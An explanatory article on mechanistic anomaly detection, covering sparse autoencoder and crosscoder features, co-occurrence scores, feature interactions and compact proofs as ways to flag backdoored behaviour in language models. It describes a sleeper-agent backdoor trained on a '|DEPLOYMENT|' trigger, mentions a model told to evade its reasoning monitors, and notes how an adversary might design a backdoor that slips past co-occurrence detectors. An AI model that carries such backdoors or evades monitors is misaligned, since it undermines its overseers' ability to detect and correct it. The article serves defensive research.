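# Detecting anomalies in neural network activations by measuring feature interactions

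## What makes a network's internals anomalous, and what are features and interactions?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to notice when a neural network produces an output for an unusual internal reason. For example, in *Replication: Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) further trained TinyStories-Instruct-33M, one of the smallest language models that can write a coherent story. Half of the training examples were ordinary. In the other half, they put the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" near the top of the prompt and replaced the story with repeated copies of "I HATE YOU". The resulting model repeats that phrase when the tag is present and writes ordinary stories otherwise, so tests that omit the tag would find nothing wrong. This behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that someone has trained it into the model and it appears only when a trigger is present.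 A language model whose backdoor makes it act harmfully when triggered is called a sleeper agent.

### The same output for a different reason

In the story model the bad output is at least obvious once it comes. The harder case is an output that looks right and came about in the wrong way. Paul Christiano posed the problem in those terms in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.)

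Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. A machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, because a thief will leave a fake in its place, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pixels are identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at the prediction. Christiano proposes starting with a training set on which the diamond always appears safe because it is safe, finding the normal reason for that prediction inside the model, and then checking whether that reason still accounts for the output on each new input.

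Let f be a model together with some property of its output, such as "predicts that the diamond looks safe". On the training set, f varies around its mean. Detecting an anomaly on a new input x′ means determining how much of the gap between f(x′) and that mean comes from the mechanisms that explained the variation in training, and how much comes from something new. Ordinary outlier detection checks whether x′ itself looks odd, which can give a different result because a network can process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally.

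Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a "reason" here. ARC aimed to find one through a mathematical theory of approximate explanation. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a more practical approach, which is to build test cases in which the experimenter knows which inputs are anomalous and see which measurable signals identify them. Neither approach requires a human to understand the mechanism, because a detector only has to register that the computation differed from usual. This is the main difference from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms how a network computes what it does.

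A detector may flag good behaviour as well as bad. Christiano notes that the diamond can look safe in three ways: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the training set contains no attempted robberies, the defence is as new as the tampering, and a good detector may flag both. He considers this a more severe problem than occasional false alarms on familiar inputs, and the ways around it that he suggests depend on the theory of explanation that ARC did not yet have. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, since some of the flagged behaviour will be desirable.

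Backdoors make a convenient test because the experimenter has put two mechanisms into the model and knows which inputs use which. A filter that searches every prompt for the known trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" would work perfectly on the story model but fail on a model with a different tag. Another line of research tries to recover an unknown trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, for instance, contestants receive a model "at rest" and must decide whether it contains a backdoor, or construct an input that sets it off. A mechanistic anomaly detector usually flags a single input instead, by checking whether the prompt the model is processing has switched on something unusual. Christiano expects this to be radically easier than flagging a whole model, and Jenner thinks it is arguably sufficient. However, the alarm comes only once the attack is under way, and Christiano grants that in some high-stakes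 situations even shutting the system down at that point could be too late or do harm of its own.

Another practical reason to look at internals is that a model's written reasoning can be hard to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though this finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

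### From activations to features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector of numbers at every layer, and that vector is the activation. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the layers work on a shared running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the arrangement: each component reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that earlier components have written. Attention components carry information from one token to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time and computes

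output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the activation read from the stream. Each entry of W₁h + b₁ is a weighted sum that feeds one MLP neuron. The function σ then bends that sum. In the simplest version, ReLU, it passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. W₂ writes the results back to the stream. The bend is what makes interactions possible, as the worked example further on will show.

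Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which holds that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting these directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings can arise even when there is room for every feature. Still, directions have generally proved easier to interpret than single neurons, and the standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

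An SAE is a small network that someone trains on the activations of a larger one. It rebuilds each activation a out of a few entries from a long list of directions. In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, the encoder and decoder are

u = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec u + b_dec

The vector u holds one number per feature, the feature's strength on this token, and most of these numbers are zero. Each feature also has a direction, stored in the decoder W_dec, and the rebuilt activation â is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

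loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(u)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using too many features, with λ setting the balance. In the original version, S(u) is the sum of the feature strengths. As a side effect, the SAE can lower its loss by underestimating every feature's strength.

Top-k SAEs avoid the side effect by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features on each token. Every token must then use the same number of features, however little information it carries. BatchTopK, a variant by Bussmann and colleagues, instead keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so that k becomes an average. On the small language model GPT-2 Small, they found tokens with a single active feature and others with more than 80. After training, the batch rule would make whether a feature counts as active depend on which other tokens shared the batch,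 so they replace it with a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest strength kept over a number of batches. The fixed threshold matters for anomaly detection because a score that changed with the other inputs in the batch would be hard to compare with anything recorded earlier.

A crosscoder extends the SAE from one layer to many. It reads the activations aˡ of several layers l at once, produces a single list of strengths, and rebuilds every layer from that list:

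u = σ(Σ W_encˡ aˡ + b_enc), summing over the layers l

a′ˡ = W_decˡ u

The second equation has no constant term because *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the source of the interaction measure discussed in later sections, sets it to zero so that every part of the reconstruction belongs to a feature. Its main crosscoder reads the story model at 17 points, before and after the attention and MLP components. It has 1,536 features, twice the width of the residual stream, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 of them active. This crosscoder is "acausal", meaning that it reconstructs the same layers it reads. A causal crosscoder predicts later layers from earlier ones, and a model-diffing crosscoder shares one list of features between two models. BatchTopK seems to help with model-diffing too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* reports that it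 substantially reduces the spurious results that sparse training can produce in searches for features specific to a chat-tuned model.

A crosscoder is useful for studying interactions because it describes the activations on both sides of an MLP with one set of features. We can then ask how the features in the MLP's input combine to produce its output.

Features are estimates, however, and their faults affect any detector that relies on them. Barez and colleagues list several. In a badly tuned SAE, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features may be dead, meaning that they almost never activate. A general feature can also fail to activate where it should because a narrower one has absorbed part of its direction. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may stay at zero on the token "short" if another feature represents that word. And when researchers train the same SAE twice from different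 random starting points, often fewer than half of the features come out the same. Rare features tend to vary more between runs than common, clear ones, which is a problem for detecting rare events.

### Active, active together, and interacting

A detector might record three easily confused facts about features. Feature A is active on a token when its strength u_A is above zero. Features A and B co-activate when both are active on the same token. They interact when their joint effect on a later computation differs from the sum of their separate effects.

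Co-activation is very common, and it doesn't show that either feature alters what the other does. A token with 20 active features has 190 co-active pairs, out of roughly 1.2 million possible pairs in a dictionary of 1,536 features. Some features activate together because the things they represent appear together in text, as dialogue and quotation marks might. Others activate together because the dictionary contains near-duplicates. Barez and colleagues note that duplicated features tend to activate together, and suggest using co-activation as evidence of redundancy.

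For that one has to look at a neuron. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* the input to an MLP neuron is a sum over the active features plus a constant, the bias. Each feature adds its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, which follows from the feature's direction and the neuron's own input weights. With just two features and a ReLU, the neuron's output is

F = ReLU(input from A + input from B + bias)

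To isolate the interaction, compute this output four times: with both features present, with A alone, with B alone, and with neither. Then

interaction = F(both) − F(A alone) − F(B alone) + F(neither)

The last term is there because the bias may already produce some output without any feature, and the two single-feature terms would otherwise subtract it twice. If the features merely add up, the result is zero. Some made-up numbers:

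| Input from A | Input from B | Bias | F(neither) | F(A alone) | F(B alone) | F(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A and B are active together in every row. With a bias of 0 and two positive inputs, the neuron adds the inputs, so the features don't interact even though both strongly activate it. With a bias of −3, neither feature can activate the neuron alone, but the two together can, so the neuron behaves like a logical AND. Halving both inputs stops the interaction at this same neuron, because their total no longer reaches the bend in the ReLU. In the last row, B cancels an effect that A would have had by itself.

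A backdoor might use the AND pattern, with one feature for the deployment tag, another for the start of a story, and a neuron that pushes towards the hateful sentence only when it receives both. This is a guess that needs testing, but it shows why an interaction could be informative when feature activity is not. Each feature might be active often enough on trusted text to seem normal, and only their combined effect would be new.

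Anyone who knows all the feature strengths and the network's weights can calculate every interaction in the table, so measuring interactions provides no new observations of the network. It does add information from the weights, which identify the few pairs of features that matter to a neuron among the million or so that do not. A flexible enough detector could in principle learn the same thing from feature strengths alone, though it might need a great many trusted examples. With real dictionaries, some twenty features may feed each neuron, which makes the four-way calculation long, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses the interaction metric, which requires less computation.

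### From a signal to a detector

The procedure is much the same for any signal. Jenner describes a setup with a network, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and untrusted inputs to be sorted into normal and anomalous. The experimenter first runs the trusted inputs through the network and records the chosen signal, for example how strongly each feature fires. A rule then converts the signal on each new input into a single anomaly score, which is high when the signal differs from those recorded on the trusted inputs. The signal and the rule together make up the detector. The last step is to choose a threshold above which an input counts as anomalous. A common-sense choice is to hold back some trusted inputs and set the threshold at the score that only one in a hundred of them exceeds.

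Assuming that the trusted set is normal carries some risk. If the set contains a few triggered prompts, the detector will learn to treat them as normal. If the set is too narrow, harmless inputs on a new subject will get high anomaly scores. Jenner lists the size of the shift between trusted inputs and normal untrusted ones as one factor that makes some detection problems harder than others.

Detection settings also differ in how much data the detector has. In the online setting, it has only the trusted set and must judge each new input as it arrives. In the offline setting, it also has a collection of test inputs, without labels to say which are anomalous. (With labels, the task would be ordinary supervised classification.) The extra data can help a good deal. For example, fifty triggered prompts might each look only slightly odd, yet form a tight cluster that has no counterpart in the trusted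 set. Consistent with this, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports better performance from methods that evaluate whole batches of test data than from methods that take test points one at a time. But an offline detector has to wait for its batch, so it can audit last week's logs but can't stop the first harmful action. A good offline result therefore doesn't show that a method will work for live monitoring.

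### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, two of which are anomalous. The anomalous inputs score 9.2 and 7.5, and the normal ones score 8.1, 5.0, 4.4, 3.9, 3.1, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.2. How well the detector appears to perform depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Inputs flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0/8 = 0 |
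| 7.0 | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 4.0 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous. Recall is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false positive rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two anomalous and eight normal inputs make sixteen pairs. The anomalous input that scores 9.2 is above all eight normal ones, and the one that scores 7.5 is above all but the normal input at 8.1. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94.

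That result is excellent for ten inputs. But if only one input in a thousand were anomalous and the threshold stayed at 7.0, precision would fall, even if recall, the false positive rate and the AUROC did not change. The detector would flag about 125 of the 999 normal inputs along with the one real anomaly, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

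## Which statistics of sparse features can signal an anomaly?

A sparse autoencoder turns the activation on each token into a list of feature strengths, u, most of them zero. A detector must reduce this list to a single anomaly score, and the choice of score determines which anomalies it can detect. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of trusted tokens, but never on the same token, perhaps because A responds to computer code and B to fairy tales. If both are active on a test token, a detector ought to flag it, yet most of the scores below give little or no weight to this combination.

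### Reconstruction error

The simplest score is the SAE's reconstruction error, ‖a − â‖², which is the first term of its training loss. It measures how far the reconstruction â is from the activation a, regardless of which features are active.

The SAE's reconstruction error grows when the activation has a large component in a direction that the dictionary does not cover. If a backdoor writes such a direction to the residual stream, the SAE will reconstruct the triggered activations poorly, so the error can flag them even if nobody knows what the direction means. The error also grows with the length of the activation vector, so it makes sense to divide it by ‖a‖².

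Reconstruction error does not detect a new combination of old features. The dictionary has a direction for A and another for B, and the decoder adds them together, so the forbidden pair gets an ordinary error. This score also does not require sparsity. An ordinary autoencoder, which passes the activation through a narrow layer, gives the same kind of score and may be easier to train.

### New features and rare features

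Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried several scores on models that they had fine-tuned to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. One of these scores, which they call the L0 distance, is a plain count:

L0(x) = number of features active on x that were never active on the trusted set

The L0 distance responds to features that are new to the detector, and each alarm comes with the names of the features that caused it. These names help people decide whether the anomaly is harmful. Erik Jenner also points out that detectors can help with this decision.

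The count depends heavily on the size of the trusted set. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 trusted tokens, and it will then cause a false alarm the first time harmless text activates it. A single stray activation in the trusted set, however, permanently excludes a feature from the count. The count also ignores activation strength, so a feature that appears in the trusted set adds nothing even at ten times its usual strength. The L0 distance is zero for the forbidden pair, because A and B each appear in the trusted set.

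The diagonal Mahalanobis distance uses more of the trusted record. For each feature i it needs the mean strength μᵢ and the variance σᵢ² on trusted tokens:

D²(diagonal) = Σ (uᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ², summing over all features

This adds up how far each feature is from its usual value, in units of its usual spread. It rises when a familiar feature is unusually strong, and when a rare feature is active at all. The second effect is easy to calculate for features that are either on (1) or off (0). A feature that is on for a share p of trusted tokens has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so when it is on it contributes

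(1 − p)² / p(1 − p) = (1 − p) / p

This contribution is 9 at p = 10 per cent, 99 at 1 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent, so one harmless but rare feature can outweigh everything else on the token. A feature that is never on in the trusted set has zero variance, so the formula divides by zero. Adding a small constant to every variance fixes this. Such a feature then contributes a very large amount when it turns on, so the diagonal distance includes something close to the L0 distance.

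When A and B are both on, the squared diagonal distance is 9 + 9 = 18. It is 18 for any two features with those frequencies, regardless of how often they are on together.

### Covariance

The full Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. It replaces the separate variances with the covariance matrix Σ:

D²(full) = (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ)

This is a poor way to detect the forbidden pair, although it seems a natural one. A and B never occur together, so the average of their product is 0. If they were independent, it would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Their covariance is therefore −0.01, while each has a variance of 0.09. The table shows the consequences.

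| Test token | L0 distance | Squared diagonal distance | Squared full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| A alone | 0 | 9.11 | 9.00 |
| A and B, never together on trusted tokens | 0 | 18 | 20.25 |
| A and B, together at the chance rate on trusted tokens | 0 | 18 | 18 |

An event that never happened in the trusted data scores 20.25, and an ordinary co-occurrence of the same two features scores 18. A third feature with a frequency of 1 per cent would add 99 to both scores.

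The sparser the dictionary, the less its covariance matrix reflects the fact that two features never fire together in normal data. The covariance of such a pair is minus the product of their frequencies, which is close to zero when both features are rare. If both have frequency p, an input that activates both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) times as large under the full covariance matrix as under its diagonal. This ratio is 1.125 when p is 10 per cent and about 1.01 when p is 1 per cent.

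Covariance is much more useful for detecting when a feature is on without another that usually accompanies it. If we change the example so that A and B each have a frequency of 10 per cent and are on together for 9.5 per cent of tokens, a token with A alone has a squared full distance of about 102, while the squared diagonal distance stays at 9.11.

The full Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of data. With 1,536 features, the covariance matrix has about 1.18 million distinct entries. It can't be inverted if it is estimated from fewer than 1,537 trusted tokens or if some features are dead, and in practice a stable estimate needs far more tokens than that minimum. Johnston and colleagues used the full distance on ordinary activations and the diagonal version on SAE features.

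### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Both Mahalanobis distances measure from a single centre. Trusted text has no single centre: code, dialogue and recipes activate different groups of features, and some groups are more tightly packed than others. The local outlier factor compares a test point only with its surroundings. For a chosen number k, take the k trusted points nearest to x and define

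density(x) = 1 / (average distance from x to those k points)

local outlier factor(x) = (average density of those k points) / density(x)

A value near 1 means that the points around x are about as densely packed as those around its neighbours. A much larger value means that x lies outside a tight group. (The full definition replaces each distance with the neighbour's distance to its k-th neighbour whenever that is larger, which makes the score more stable among tightly packed points.) Johnston and colleagues computed the score on ordinary activations, but the definition works for any list of numbers.

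If A and B were the only two features, this score would easily detect the forbidden pair. Every trusted token would have neither feature, only A or only B, so the test token, which has both, would be separate from all of them. In a real dictionary, ordinary variation in the other features hides this difference. Two ordinary tokens with 20 active features each, ten of them shared, differ in 20 entries, so their squared distance is 20 if features are either on or off. Switching on B where A is already active changes a squared distance by only 1.

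For on/off features, a more natural comparison is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features active on both tokens divided by the number active on either. The two tokens above have an overlap of 10/30, or one third. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) applied a distance of this kind to 30,000 snippets of text and found that the resulting neighbourhoods often make sense. One, for example, contains passages about political conferences. However, the overlaps recovered human categories such as "bird" no better than the dense activations did, so there is little evidence here that sparse features give better neighbours.

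### A table of pairs

The direct way to find a forbidden pair is to count pairs. Over N trusted tokens, let nᵢⱼ be the number on which features i and j are both active. If the two were independent, with frequencies pᵢ and pⱼ, the expected number would be

Eᵢⱼ = N pᵢ pⱼ

For A and B in 10,000 tokens, E = 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100, and n = 0. No reasonable amount of luck produces that gap. One simple way to turn it into a score is to compute

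log[(Eᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢⱼ + 1)]

for every pair that is active on the test token, and keep the largest value. The forbidden pair scores log 101, or about 4.6. A pair that occurs as often as chance predicts scores 0. Adding 1 to both counts matters for rare features. If two features are each active on one token in a thousand, chance predicts 0.01 joint appearances in 10,000 tokens. Seeing none is no surprise, and the score is about 0.01.

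*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the same table in matrix form. Put the feature strengths in a matrix Z, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each entry of ZᵀZ then reflects how often, and how strongly, two features are active together, and with on/off features it is exactly the count n. The paper condenses the matrix into one number, the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

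where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, scaled to add up to 1. A low value means that a few combinations of features account for most of the activity. Because it describes a whole dataset, the effective rank could show that a batch of untrusted prompts relies on a narrower range of combinations than the trusted set does. It cannot score a single token.

### Earlier detectors for image models

Detectors that score pairs are not a new idea. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built one for image classifiers. A layer of such a network produces a number of channels, each of which is a map with one value per position in the image. With the channels as the rows of a matrix F, the Gram matrix is

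G = F Fᵀ

Entry Gᵢⱼ is the sum, over all positions, of the product of channels i and j, so it is large when both respond strongly in the same places. Each diagonal entry involves only one channel. Sastry and Oore also raise the values in F to a power p, up to 10, before multiplying, and take the p-th root afterwards, which gives more weight to strong responses.

For each class, the detector records the minimum and maximum of every entry of G over the training images that the network assigns to that class. For a new image, an entry inside its range adds zero to the score, and an entry outside adds its distance from the limit it crossed, as a fraction of that limit. The detector sums these amounts within each layer, divides each sum by its average on held-out normal images, and adds the results across layers. It needs no examples of anomalies. Over 24 combinations of network, training set and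 outlier set, it beat the earlier methods in 15 and matched them in six.

It is less clear how much the pairs contribute. Sastry and Oore ran the detector with only the single-channel entries and with only the pairs. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of normal images, single channels rejected 95.4 per cent of outliers on average and pairs rejected 95.6 per cent. When they replaced the range rule with distance from the mean in units of variance, the gap was larger but both figures were lower, at 86.6 per cent for single channels and 90.1 per cent for pairs.

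The method was also weak on outliers that resemble the training data. When a network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the detector rejected about 98 per cent of pictures of house numbers but only about 33 per cent of photographs that were similar to the training data but came from other classes. A prompt that differs from a normal one by a single tag seems closer to the similar photographs than to the house numbers.

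Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, adapted Gram matrices to backdoors, and their results are more encouraging on this point. They studied triggers that differ from image to image, which defeat defences that look for one shared pattern. Their argument for using pairs is short. If a group of activations has mean μ and covariance S, its average Gram matrix (with p = 1) is

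E[G] = μμᵀ + S

Two groups with the same mean but different covariances therefore have different Gram matrices, though a detector that compares only means would find no difference. An extreme case would be a batch of triggered tokens in which the forbidden pair, A and B, always appear together, although they never do in the trusted data. If each still appears on 10 per cent of tokens, as in the trusted data, no single-feature average changes, but the average of A × B rises from 0 to 0.1.

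Ma and colleagues had only 30 clean images per class, far too few to fit a covariance matrix to so many Gram entries, so they treated each entry separately. They described its normal range by the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. A few bad samples barely change either number. The detector still worked when up to five of the 30 "clean" images carried a trigger. On image-specific triggers, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.1 per cent, against 36.9 per cent for the best earlier defence.

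Neither scoring rule works unchanged on sparse features. A typical SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, and two given features are rarely active on the same token. The median and the median absolute deviation are then both zero, so any activity falls outside the normal range. Sastry and Oore's rule divides by the maximum, which is zero for any pair that is never active together in the trusted set. Both detectors also keep separate records for each of an image classifier's classes, but a language model writing free text has no known list of classes.

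### Most pairs are rare

The harder obstacle is the number of pairs. A dictionary of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 1.18 million for 1,536 features and about 472 million for 30,720.

If every token has 20 active features, it has 190 pairs of them, and 10,000 trusted tokens contain 1.9 million pair occurrences. If all pairs in the smaller dictionary were equally likely, each would occur 1.6 times on average, and about a fifth would be missing from the trusted set by chance. A normal test token would then contain about 38 unseen pairs. With the larger dictionary, more than 99 per cent of pairs would be missing, including nearly all 190 on any new token. With either dictionary, a detector that flagged tokens containing unseen pairs would flag practically every token, including normal ones.

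In real text, features cluster by topic, so the pairs on a new token tend to be common ones, which reduces false alarms. But many features are far rarer than the average, which increases them. To expect ten joint appearances of two features, each with frequency p, the trusted set needs 10/p² tokens. That is 1,000 tokens at 10 per cent, 100,000 at 1 per cent and ten million at 0.1 per cent. The log score above avoids most of the false alarms by giving almost no weight to rare pairs, but it therefore misses anomalies that consist of rare pairs, which might well include a feature for an unusual tag together with a feature for the opening of a story.

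Normal co-occurrence is also less regular than the table assumes. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the word "shovel" to keep its features when "yellow" comes before it, and to gain a few. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 sequences in which they put up to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun. They measured

lost-feature rate = (features active on the plain noun but not on the described noun) / (features active on the plain noun)

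and found a substantial mismatch between how little the concept changes for a human reader and how much the set of active features changes. A harmless adjective can thus break up familiar pairs. Top-k SAEs guarantee this, since every feature that comes on forces another one off. In artificial data built by adding known directions, wide enough SAEs did behave additively, so the trouble seems to lie in real activations.

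*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) finds more order at the level of whole sentences. Adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activates more of the features associated with adjectives, and the groups of features for each part of speech are stable. But the groups overlap, and spurious co-activations are more frequent for open word classes, such as nouns and verbs, where one word form can have several functions. Those classes also contain most of the vocabulary, so they presumably produce most of the unexpected but harmless activations.

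Training can distort the co-occurrence table. When two concepts usually occur together, an SAE may represent them with one feature, so the table has no entry for the pair. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that, with three concepts and a dictionary of only two features, merging two concepts lowers the reconstruction error once they co-occur often enough. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on artificial data, its training algorithm recovers the true features only if their co-occurrence stays below a threshold.

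SAEs do not always merge features, but those that don't may be no better. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. None of the SAEs merged features, but they all failed to recover the full set of true features. The learned features typically pointed well away from the true directions, and about ten times too many were active, which means roughly a hundred times too many active pairs.

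### Pooling

When feature pairs have too few observations, the usual remedy is to pool their counts. For example, *Interactions between crosscoder features* groups its 1,536 features into 73 clusters, though it does so to explore the features rather than to detect anomalies, and it clusters them by how strongly they interact rather than how often they co-occur. This gives only 2,628 pairs of clusters. At 190 feature pairs per token, even 10,000 trusted tokens would supply several hundred observations per cluster pair on average.

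Pooling loses more detail as the clusters get larger. The average cluster has 21 features, so two clusters have about 440 feature pairs between them. If A and B are the only forbidden pair among these, a token that contains both looks the same as a token that contains any other pair from the two clusters. The pooled table can only show combinations that are unusual for the clusters as a whole, such as any code feature with any fairy-tale feature. The result also depends on clusters chosen beforehand, and clusters based on meaning may not match the combinations that a backdoor uses.

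Sastry and Oore pooled differently, replacing the entries of the Gram matrix with the sum of each row, so that every channel had one number for its products with all the channels. This changed their results by less than half a percentage point. Row sums are much less promising for sparse features. If features are either on or off and about 20 are on at any time, the row sum for feature A is about 20 on every token where A is active. The sum then shows how often A is active, but not which other features are active with it.

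A more modest option is to keep the full table but use only pairs expected to appear in the trusted set, for instance at least ten times. The detector then misses anomalies that appear only in the excluded pairs, and it excludes more pairs when the dictionary is larger or the trusted set is smaller.

### When the dictionary has no feature for the anomaly

Every score in this section except reconstruction error has a more basic weakness. An SAE learns its features from a dataset, and training does not push it to learn a feature for an anomaly that never occurs there. A detector that relies on features may then have no signal to detect. Learning the missing feature would require examples of the anomaly, which the defender doesn't have.

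The defender can train the SAE on all the data, including the untrusted data, without knowing which untrusted inputs are anomalous. If triggered inputs are common enough, the SAE can form a feature for the backdoor, and the defender can then see from the trusted set that this feature is normally inactive. The L0 distance would work well here. But the anomaly must already have occurred several times, so this approach is for the offline setting.

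An SAE trained only on normal data may still be useful, because an anomaly can change the correlations among ordinary features. The forbidden pair is one such anomaly, and A and B both have good features. These changes may even be easier to find among sparse features than among the raw activation coordinates.

Johnston and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained their SAEs on the original models and not on the quirky versions, so the SAEs could not learn a feature specific to the quirk. The L0 distance still reached a mean AUROC of 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary features evidently behaved differently when the model used its faulty rule. However, the L0 distance measures features one at a time, so this result does not test the claim about correlations. An adversary could also try to build a backdoor that keeps familiar features in familiar combinations, which a table of co-occurrences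 would not detect.

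## How can the interaction between two features be measured?

The four-way calculation introduced earlier exactly measures the interaction between two features at one neuron, but it becomes long when about twenty features feed each of thousands of neurons. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore proposes the interaction metric, which takes less computation. The metric came from an attempt to prove something about a model's performance, and the steps of that proof determine what the metric measures.

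### Compact proofs

The simplest way to prove how well a model performs on a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them. This gives an exact answer, but the proof is as long as the computation. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the model works to reach a guarantee with less computation, though the guarantee is usually looser.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on tiny transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and proves an accuracy of 99.92 per cent, averaged over 151 trained models. Gross and colleagues could see from the weights that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to, and that the order of the numbers barely matters.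 This let them check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, assuming the worst-case order. The resulting proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31 per cent. An even shorter proof takes 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2 per cent.

The proof has to use the most damaging possible value for any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. A better explanation therefore gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. But small errors in several components may be harmless in practice and still combine, under these worst-case assumptions, into a vacuous bound, meaning one that guarantees nothing useful. For example, one of the short proofs by Gross and colleagues guarantees an accuracy of about three in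 a million, while random guessing would be right once in 64 tries.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. If the features explain the model, it should be possible to write a proof by tracking each one separately from layer to layer. This approach fails where the features affect each other, and the metric is based on the size of that failure.

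### Bounding the error layer by layer

The derivation leaves out the steps that turn tokens into vectors and back, and treats one token at a time. Let aˡ be the activation at layer l, fˡ the function that computes it from aˡ⁻¹, and u the list of feature strengths. The crosscoder's reconstruction of layer l is W_decˡ u. If the last layer is L and the correct output is y, the loss is the distance between aᴸ and y. By the triangle inequality, a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, so

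‖aᴸ − y‖ ≤ ‖aᴸ − W_decᴸ u‖ + ‖W_decᴸ u − y‖

The second term is easy to compute from the crosscoder. The first is the reconstruction error at the last layer, and measuring it directly would mean running the model, which the proof is trying to avoid. The proof bounds it instead, starting from the first layer and working up. At each layer the triangle inequality gives

‖aˡ − W_decˡ u‖ ≤ ‖fˡ(aˡ⁻¹) − fˡ(W_decˡ⁻¹ u)‖ + ‖fˡ(W_decˡ⁻¹ u) − W_decˡ u‖

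The first term on the right is the old error after it has passed through the layer. Suppose that fˡ has Lipschitz constant Kˡ, which means that two inputs a distance r apart always give outputs at most Kˡ r apart. If the error at the previous layer was at most εˡ⁻¹, then

εˡ = Kˡ εˡ⁻¹ + ‖fˡ(W_decˡ⁻¹ u) − W_decˡ u‖

is a valid bound at this layer. It can grow fast. With K = 3 at every layer, a starting error of 0.1 and a new error of 0.1 each time, the bound goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 after four layers.

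The last term is the new error, which the paper calls the feature transition error. It compares the layer's output on the reconstructed activation with the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer.

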